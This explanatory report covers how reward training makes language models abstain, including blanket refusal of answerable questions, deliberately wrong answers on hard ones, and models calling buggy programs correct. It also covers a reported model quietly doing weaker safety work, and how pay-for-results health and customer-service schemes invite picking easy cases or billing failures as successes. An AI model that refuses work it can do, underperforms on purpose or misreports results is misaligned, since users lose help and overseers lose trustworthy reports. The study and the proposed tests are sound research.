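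The results also depended on how the model behaved before reward training. On a set of maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, and one version trained by reward alone never learned to. Jha and colleagues taught another version to abstain by first showing it examples. After further training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, this version abstained on 96% of the problems and solved 2%, whereas the original model had solved about half.

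Changing the reward for abstaining may also have almost no effect on coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, applied the TruthRL method to three models and three sets of factual questions. Moving the abstention reward between −0.5 and +0.5 changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, coverage was 38% at a reward of −0.5 and 46% at +0.5, whereas the rule predicts that coverage falls as the reward rises.

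Telling a model how cautious to be may not give much control either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), raising the requested confidence threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage on one question set by only two percentage points.

### Why can training lead to blanket refusal?

Penalising a model for wrong answers during training can make it decline questions it can answer reliably. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and got 70% right when it answered.

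| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of 2.9, it kept answering because training raised its accuracy above 75% before its answer rate could fall to zero.

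*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how refusal can spread from hard questions to easy ones when answering everything would lose points on average and a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. The software-repair system in the earlier example meets the first condition with a penalty of 3. Attempting an easy fault earns 0.80 points on average, but attempting all 100 faults loses 14 points. If training can only raise or lower the system's general tendency to attempt faults, it will lower that tendency, and the system will start declining easy faults too.

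The system may then get stuck attempting very little. If it attempts a fault with probability *a*, training changes its willingness to attempt in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*) times the average gain from an attempt. That factor is 0.25 when *a* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *a* is 1%, so training does little to correct a system that rarely attempts anything. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect weakens by the same factor. The average reward still rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress.

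In one study, a small model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A larger model eventually began answering again in a single run.

Che and colleagues propose making the model always give an answer and a confidence level, and withholding low-confidence answers only once the system is in use. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar approach, training models only for accuracy and using a separate tool to decide which answers to withhold. When both answered the same share of questions, this approach had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. A person sets the threshold for withholding answers and can change it without retraining the model.

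Another remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In *TIAR* (2026), a model that abstains gains 1 point if all its other attempts at the question fail and loses 1 point if they all succeed. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), removing the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions led to many more false refusals and much lower accuracy. These methods suit quiz questions, which have known answers and which a model can attempt repeatedly, but a customer's problem may allow only one attempt.

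### Did the models avoid hard questions in particular?

On a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time. That is mostly sensible, since it had little chance of being right. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, about 84% of the questions that TruthRL models declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The original model had got the other 16% right, though some of those answers may have been lucky.

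Bottman and Oblomkov measured difficulty by how often the original model solved each maths problem in eight attempts. At a penalty of 2.9, the trained model abstained on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times and on 1% of the rest. It declined harder problems more often, but far less often than would have maximised its expected reward, since at that penalty answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of success is above 75%.

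The clearest sign of models avoiding hard questions comes from an experiment in which giving a wrong answer could serve as a way to decline. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to give an answer and a confidence level *c* between 0 and 1. In one family of rewards, a correct answer earned 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earned −*kc*², where *k* sets the weight on accurate confidence.

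A model with a chance of success *p* that honestly reports *c* = *p* earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. When *k* is 1, this equals *p*², so trying is always worthwhile. When *k* is 2, the model earns an average of −0.12 on a question where its chance of success is 30%. It does better by giving a useless answer with a confidence close to 0, which earns about 0.

The table shows one small model's accuracy on questions it had to answer from supplied documents. Some questions were harder because the researchers had removed documents needed to answer them.

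| Reward used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Confidence also counts, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Confidence also counts, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With *k* = 2, the model gave 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than when only correctness counted. Tan and colleagues suggest that it was choosing harder questions to answer wrongly. Some models trained with rewards of this kind gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the same reward, however, accuracy hardly fell on two other question sets and fell to almost zero on a third, whatever the difficulty.

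A model can also avoid a hard case by reporting that nothing is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models short programs, half of which contained a bug. Calling a program correct always earned a fixed reward, while calling it buggy earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Before training, one model identified 66% of the buggy programs. When searching for a bug earned 5% less on average than calling the program correct, the model called every buggy program correct within 20 training steps. When searching earned twice as much, the model identified 74% of the bugs at the end of training. When it earned three times as much, the model identified 93% but also called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

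The models may still detect the problems they stop reporting. In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before training. The classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle after the trained models had begun giving the same answer to nearly all of them.

### Agents that choose their own jobs

Researchers chose the questions in these training experiments. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) instead let eight language models choose jobs in a simulated market. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could bid for some of 16 listed jobs or spend the round training a skill. Good work raised its public reputation, which helped it win later jobs.

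The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15% of the market, mostly by charging low prices. When the researchers tied pay to the quality of the work, agents responded at least partly by spending more time training to improve their skills. But in the main experiments, the researchers generated the quality of the work from a numerical skill level instead of having the agents do the jobs. The results for profits, market share and reputation don't show whether agents avoided jobs they were likely to do badly.

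*Diagon* (2026) describes a market in which language models post, bid for and carry out tasks, then judge and pay for one another's work. Researchers could study selection in such a market by varying task difficulty and recording which tasks no model takes.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. The weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so it is not evidence of score-seeking.

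No published study appears to have trained a language model on the real outcomes of people's cases, let it decline cases, and measured whom it turned away. The experiments with abstention rewards use questions with known answers, where declining to answer harms no one.

### An experiment that would test for selection

A company could run the missing experiment with customers' software faults. Before training, it would have the original model attempt copies of each fault several times, so that later refusals couldn't affect the measure of difficulty. It would then train copies of the model with the same options for declining but different rewards. One group would be rewarded for its success rate on the faults it accepted, with a fault counting as repaired only if it stayed repaired for a month. A second group would be rewarded for the success rate on all faults assigned to it, no matter who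 eventually handled them.

The company would then assign new faults to the trained models at random and track every fault, including those the models declined. It would also record when customers gave up or when a model repaired only part of a fault. As in the earlier check, it would make the models attempt a random sample of the declined faults for which failure would be safe.

If the first group declined more hard faults than the second, that would be evidence that scoring only accepted cases causes selection. Comparing the random sample with the other declined faults would help show whether customers were worse off.

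The company would need to train several models with each reward, because chance can change how training ends. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle experiments, two training runs with the same reward looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one model was still giving mostly honest answers at the end.

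## Do AI services paid by results have reason to pick easy cases?

A company that sells an AI service may prefer easy cases regardless of what its system has learned, because the company decides which customers to look for and how to charge them. Some medical firms have a reason to prefer easy cases under ACCESS, a new Medicare scheme, and so do companies that are paid for each conversation their customer-service software resolves.

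ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) began on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years. Payerchin (2026), in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*, describes it as part of a move away from paying for the number of services. Participating firms use technology to treat long-term illnesses. In some, clinicians use AI tools, and in others software delivers the treatment while a clinician supervises. CMS's *Request for Applications*, the scheme's founding document, gives as one example an exercise programme for muscle and joint pain that combines AI guidance with a physical therapist's oversight. Not every firm relies on AI, but CMS notes that the payment method follows a trend in how AI services are priced. Sellers of these services can more easily afford to be paid only for success because serving one more customer costs them little.

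### How ACCESS pays

Patients in traditional Medicare choose a firm and enrol with it for 12 months. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027, sets the full payment for a patient's first year at $360 for early problems such as high blood pressure, $420 for diabetes, heart disease or moderate kidney disease, $180 for chronic pain, and $180 for depression and anxiety. Medicare pays 80% and the patient 20%, although a firm may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone.

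The firm measures each patient at the start, and those measurements determine the patient's targets. A patient meets the blood pressure target if the systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) ends below 130 or falls by at least 15 points. The final rule is stricter than the example in the request for applications, which used a 10-point fall. The table applies the rule to several starting readings, including three from CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026).

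| Systolic pressure at the start | Highest final reading that counts as success | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 129 | Can rise by 3 |
| 132 | 129 | Fall of 3 |
| 140 | 129 | Fall of 11 |
| 152 | 137 | Fall of 15 |
| 160 | 145 | Fall of 15 |

CMS chose targets of this kind partly to give firms less reason to avoid patients who start far from a healthy level. Such a target helps a patient who starts at 160, who would otherwise need a fall of 31 points, but a firm still has an easier task with a patient who starts at 132.

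A patient counts as a success only after meeting every required target. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly instalments over the first six months and holds back the rest until the year is over. If at least 50% of a firm's patients succeed, the firm receives the full payment for all of them. Below 50%, the payment falls in proportion. A firm with a 40% success rate earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80% of the full amount. It has already received 50%, so it gets another 30%. The reduction can't exceed 50%.

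### When does a hard patient cost the firm money?

In the table below, one unit is the full yearly payment for one patient. Each pair of rows compares a firm that enrolled 100 patients to the same firm if it had never enrolled 20 of those who later failed. The firm always bills for all 12 months.

| Patients | Successes | Success rate | Share of full payment | Units earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
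| 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 80 |
| 80 | 40 | 50% | 100% | 80 |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 100% | 100 |
| 80 | 60 | 75% | 100% | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 50% | 40 |

The firm with 40 successes earns 80 units whether it treats 100 patients or 80, so it saves money by avoiding the 20 extra patients and loses no revenue. Suppose the firm waives the patients' share, so that a unit is worth $288 on the $360 track, and each patient costs $150 to treat. Its profit is $8,040 with 100 patients and $11,040 with 80.

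This happens at any success rate between 25% and 50%. If *N* is the number of patients, *S* the number of successes and *r* the full payment, the firm earns:

*N* × *r* × (*S* ÷ *N*) ÷ 0.5 = 2*rS*

The number of patients cancels out. Each success earns two full payments of *r* and each failure earns nothing, so a patient with a chance of success *p* brings in 2*pr* on average. At the invented cost of $150 per patient, enrolling a patient is profitable only if that chance is above 26%.

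Above the threshold, the incentive reverses. The firm with 60 successes loses 20 units if it avoids the 20 patients who fail, because Medicare pays for them in full. It could add 20 more patients with no chance of success, and Medicare would still pay for all 120. A firm that does well therefore has a financial reason to accept some hard cases, which a surgeon with a good published death rate doesn't have.

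But the same firm has little financial reason to help them. Once half of its patients are on course to succeed, it earns nothing extra this year for further successes. The firm could concentrate on the most promising patients and give the others as little care as the rules allow, as some British employment firms did when they "parked" clients. CMS requires "active care" for each monthly payment, including contact with the patient and regular measurements, but it sets no minimum intensity beyond what is clinically appropriate.

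When the success rate is below 25%, a firm receives half a payment for each patient, whether or not that patient succeeds. In the example, that is $144, slightly less than the cost of treatment, but a firm could still make money by enrolling many people and doing very little for them. This is unlikely to work for long, because CMS may remove firms with poor results.

These calculations assume that the firm knows how many patients will succeed. A firm with 50 patients, each with an even chance of success, will often fall short of 50% through bad luck, and good luck won't earn it more. It would lose about 6% of its payment on average, compared with about 1% for a firm with 1,000 such patients. Small firms near the threshold therefore have reason to look for patients with better than even chances, much as Dutch employment firms were more selective with small groups of clients.

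Selection is also more profitable if the firm has limited places. If the firm with 40 successes could swap 20 patients who will fail for 20 who each have a 60% chance of success, it would expect 52 successes and earn 100 units instead of 80.

The threshold is 50% for all firms until the end of 2027, but CMS plans to raise it with each year a firm takes part. If it rose to 70%, the firm with 60 successes among 100 patients would earn 86 units, and about the same without 14 of the patients who failed. A higher threshold gives firms a stronger reason to help more of their patients, but it also means more firms earn nothing from a patient who fails.

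### Which patients look unpromising?

Since patients must meet every target, those with several conditions are likely to fail more often. On the $360 track, someone of normal weight whose only problem is high blood pressure must reach the blood pressure target and not gain more than 5% in weight. Someone who also has obesity, high cholesterol and early signs of diabetes must meet four targets, including losing 5% of their weight or bringing their body mass index below 30.

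If each target had an 80% chance of being met and the results were independent, the first patient would have a 64% chance of success and the second 41%. The real gap is probably smaller, because losing weight also tends to lower blood pressure. But the firm receives the same payment for both, and the second patient may well need more care. *Assessing ACCESS*, from the consultancy McDermott+, reports that providers and technology companies have questioned these payments, which are the same however ill a patient is. *ACCESS*, from NAACOS, an association of doctors' and hospitals' groups accountable for Medicare patients' costs, calls the rates lower than expected. Lower rates mean a firm can afford to treat fewer hard patients at a loss.

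CMS pays less for the easiest patients. A firm generally gets $180 instead of the usual $360 for a new patient who already meets every target. The request for applications makes an exception for patients on the two heart and metabolic tracks who were referred by another clinician. The firm can receive the full first-year payment for these patients even if they already meet every target and it only has to keep them there. This rewards firms for working with patients' own doctors, but it also gives them a strong reason to seek healthy referred patients.

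A second possible deduction might also lead firms to avoid people who tend to see many doctors. Medicare cuts the payment if more than 10% of a firm's patients start certain similar services elsewhere, such as physical therapy for the same back pain. If 20% do so, the firm earns 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of the payment. Medicare applies only the larger of the two deductions, though, so a firm already losing 20% because of poor outcomes would lose nothing more in this case.

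### Can a firm remove patients who are doing badly?

Once a patient has enrolled, a firm can end the arrangement only in limited circumstances, such as when the patient moves away, loses Medicare eligibility or can't be reached despite honest efforts. Patients may leave or switch firms after 90 days.

Driving a patient out with poor service would not improve a firm's success rate, because CMS's payment rules count people who leave or lose contact as failures. The comparison between 100 and 80 patients therefore applies mainly to people who never enrolled. This rule is similar to the proposal to keep every assigned patient on a surgeon's record, except that the firm still influences who joins.

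Patients who move out of the firm's area or become ineligible drop out of the calculation. That is fair to the firm, which can no longer treat them. But it gives the firm a reason to look for evidence of ineligibility mainly among patients who are doing badly, just as New York's cardiologists had reason to document shock in patients who might die.

Firms may also be able to drop difficult patients during the first 60 days. CMS cancels an enrolment if it doesn't receive the patient's starting measurements within that time. A firm that had already found a patient difficult could withhold the measurements, and the patient would presumably never count towards its results. The firm would lose the payments for that patient, and CMS could notice if one firm had many cancelled enrolments.

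A firm can also choose when to take the final measurements. Under the request for applications, firms were to report results at the end of the year, even for patients who had reached their targets earlier, to check that the improvement had lasted. The later rules let a firm report success up to 90 days early for heart and metabolic conditions, and up to 180 days early for pain, depression and anxiety. If the patient then gets worse, the success still counts, although CMS will use the later figures for monitoring. A firm could therefore wait for a good reading and report it, as American training centres timed trainees' exits to suit their targets.

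Starting measurements matter as much as final ones. A patient whose starting blood pressure is recorded as 160 instead of 150 can succeed with a final reading of 145 instead of 135. To prevent this, CMS requires an average of at least three blood pressure readings from an approved device that transmits them directly, and it forbids staff from typing them in. But it accepts weights that patients report from their own scales, and it has to rely on questionnaires for pain, depression and anxiety. CMS can audit all of these measurements and take back payments, but a patient's account of pain is hard to check.

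### Who gets to enrol?

A firm has the most freedom to choose its patients before enrolment. CMS excludes some people for whom remote care may be unsafe or unsuitable, including those with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or moderate to severe dementia, and frail people aged 81 or over. Firms may propose further exclusions when they apply, but they need a reason based on patient safety and approval from CMS, and they can't exclude an entire condition.

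That should stop a firm from openly refusing everyone with diabetes, for example, but approval depends on what CMS can learn from a written explanation, which the application form limits to 500 characters. A rule that excludes people with several poorly controlled conditions might protect patients who need to see a doctor in person, and it might also raise the firm's success rate.

The request for applications doesn't explicitly require firms to accept every eligible person who asks to join for the first time, although each firm's agreement with CMS may. A firm doesn't have to offer a second year, but if it does, it can refuse an existing patient only for the same limited reasons that allow it to end an enrolment early.

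Firms can also select patients through advertising and registration. A firm that promotes its app to active people in their late sixties, or makes registration awkward for anyone without a recent phone, will attract a different group from one that works through clinics for low-income patients. It could also use software to predict who is likely to reach the targets and advertise to them. The firm would not have to refuse any patient. Insurers can attract healthier members in much the same way.

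CMS's publicity should weaken this kind of selection. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a November notice to pharmacists, reports that CMS was sending Medicare patients letters about the scheme. The people who respond may be quite different from those a firm would have looked for.

### What will public results and the control group show?

CMS plans to publish each firm's risk-adjusted results in a public directory, starting in winter 2028 according to its *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*. Until then, firms' payments depend on an unadjusted success rate. Publication could give a firm above the payment threshold a reason to keep helping its remaining patients, because further successes would still improve its public record. But, as with surgeons, it could also give firms a reason to avoid patients with unrecorded risks.

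CMS will also use a control group. When a firm checks whether someone is eligible, CMS's system randomly assigns that person either to be allowed to join or to wait 12 months with their usual Medicare care, at first in a ratio of nine to one. This lets researchers estimate how people would have fared without the service. The starting measurements can't show this, because people often seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway.

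Suppose 50 of a firm's 100 patients meet their targets, and the control group suggests that 35 would have done so without the firm. The firm receives full payment, although it produced only 15 of the successes. Under the request for applications, the control group's results don't affect a firm's pay, so a firm still gains from enrolling people who are likely to recover on their own.

The control group is also a limited test of selection. Assignment happens only after a firm has found someone and checked their eligibility, so anyone the firm never approached, or talked out of applying, is in neither group. A comparison could show that the scheme helps people who try to join, even if the sickest never hear about it. To detect this, researchers could use Medicare's records to compare the people whose eligibility firms checked with everyone else who has the same conditions. They could also examine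 people who were free to join but whom the firm did not enrol.

It is too early to know whether any of this is happening. PALTmed (2026), an association for doctors who care for older patients, reported in April that CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had not treated Medicare patients before. By the July launch there were nearly 200, including Noom, Weight Watchers and Headspace (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*). CMS does not appear to have published the number of patients enrolled or their characteristics. The first patients will complete their year in July 2027, and firms then have 60 days to report the results. Many firms may not yet know which Medicare patients respond best to their programmes, so selection could increase as they gain experience.

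Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that CMS will add tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting smoking on 1 April 2027. Patients with heart failure or addiction vary widely in how ill they are, so a single payment and a single set of targets could leave services more room to pick easy cases than they do for high blood pressure, though much will depend on how CMS sets the targets.

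### Software paid for each resolved conversation

Some companies that sell AI customer-service agents charge by results. In 2023, Intercom began charging $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. Under its 2025 terms, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk adopted a similar charge in 2024. It waits for a period without new messages, then uses software to assess whether the agent dealt with the request. Sierra agrees with each client on what counts as a success, such as a solved problem or a customer persuaded not to cancel, and usually charges nothing if a person has to take over.

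In all three cases, the client's own staff normally handle whatever the software can't. The seller loses a fee when that happens, but the client pays for the employee's time.

The share of conversations that an agent resolves depends heavily on what customers ask. A hypothetical agent might resolve 90% of questions about deliveries but only 30% of disputes about bills.

| Per 100 conversations | Online shop | Bank |
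|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 80 | 30 |
| Disputes | 20 | 70 |
| Conversations resolved | 72 + 6 = 78 | 27 + 21 = 48 |
| Seller's income at $0.99 each | $77.22 | $47.52 |

The agent is equally capable in both columns, but the seller earns 63% more from the shop. A seller that charges everyone one price therefore has reason to pursue clients with simple questions, or to ask the bank for a higher price. The client can also affect the rate by sending the agent only simple questions.

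A falling rate can even reflect better service. If the shop adds a page where customers can track their parcels, and 60 of the 80 simple questions disappear, the agent resolves 24 of the remaining 40 conversations. Its rate falls from 78% to 60%, although fewer customers have a problem. The seller's income falls by more than two thirds, so the seller has little financial reason to suggest such a page.

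Within a single client's business, a fee for each success gives the seller less reason to avoid hard conversations than a published death rate gives a surgeon to avoid hard cases. A failed attempt costs the seller only the computing. If the fee is $0.99 and an attempt costs $0.10, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 10%. The seller would have reason to hand over a dispute with a 30% chance of success only if it needed a long and expensive exchange. If the exchange cost $0.50, for example, the chance would have to be above 51% to justify an attempt.

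The greater risk is that the seller counts failures as successes. A customer who gives up in frustration may look the same as one who leaves satisfied. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 60 get the help they need, 10 give up and 30 ask for a person. If every customer who doesn't ask for a person counts as a success, the seller charges for 70. If the seller then makes its staff harder to reach and another 10 customers give up, it charges for 80 without helping anyone else.

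Zendesk's extra check should catch some of these cases, but software that reads only the conversation can't detect whether the refund arrived. A client could find out by recording how many "resolved" customers come back within a week about the same problem, and by asking a random sample of the others. It could also send some conversations of every kind directly to its staff and compare the results, which would show how much the agent adds to what staff would have achieved.

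No public study appears to have tested whether Intercom, Sierra or Zendesk avoids difficult clients or conversations. Charging by result gives sellers a motive for some kinds of selection, but those that want to keep their clients also have reasons to resist it. A bank can change supplier if it finds that its hardest customers are poorly served, whereas a patient refused by a surgeon may have no alternative.

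### Has the company selected, or has the AI learned to?

If a client notices that its AI agent now passes most billing disputes to staff, the fee may be a cause, but only through the vendor's decisions about the agent. Tests could help separate this from other possible causes.

| Possible cause | What a test would show |
|---|---|
| An employee set up a rule that sends disputes to staff | The model never receives the disputes, and it attempts them when the rule is switched off |
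| The company told the model to hand over slow cases | Handovers fall when testers remove the instruction |
| The company picked the version with the highest success rate | Rejected versions hand over fewer disputes under the same instructions |
| Training rewarded the model for avoiding disputes | Handovers rose during that training and stay high under neutral instructions |

More than one cause may apply, and the last two can be hard to tell apart if the company trained each version differently. A rise in handovers during training could also be an improvement, if the model has learned to hand over disputes because staff handle them better.

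Even if the company used the fee as a reward in training, the model probably wouldn't learn to decline hard cases, because the fee carries no penalty for failure. It would be more likely to learn to make conversations look resolved. The model is more likely to learn to avoid hard cases if the company trains it on the success rate among conversations it keeps, perhaps because the company advertises that figure. Readers can't tell from a price list which reward a company used, or whether it trained on these outcomes at all.

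In ACCESS, too, either a firm or its software could select easy cases. A firm that advertises only to people with slightly raised blood pressure has selected its patients before any software treats them. An AI health coach might learn from patients' results to spend its limited time on those close to their targets, even if the firm's managers wanted it to help everyone. No one has reported a case of an AI coach doing this.

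The remedy depends on the cause. If the firm is choosing easy patients through its advertising, retraining the coach won't help, and CMS would have to change the payments or check whom the firm enrols. If the coach has learned to neglect some patients, new payment rules won't help them until the firm retrains or replaces it.
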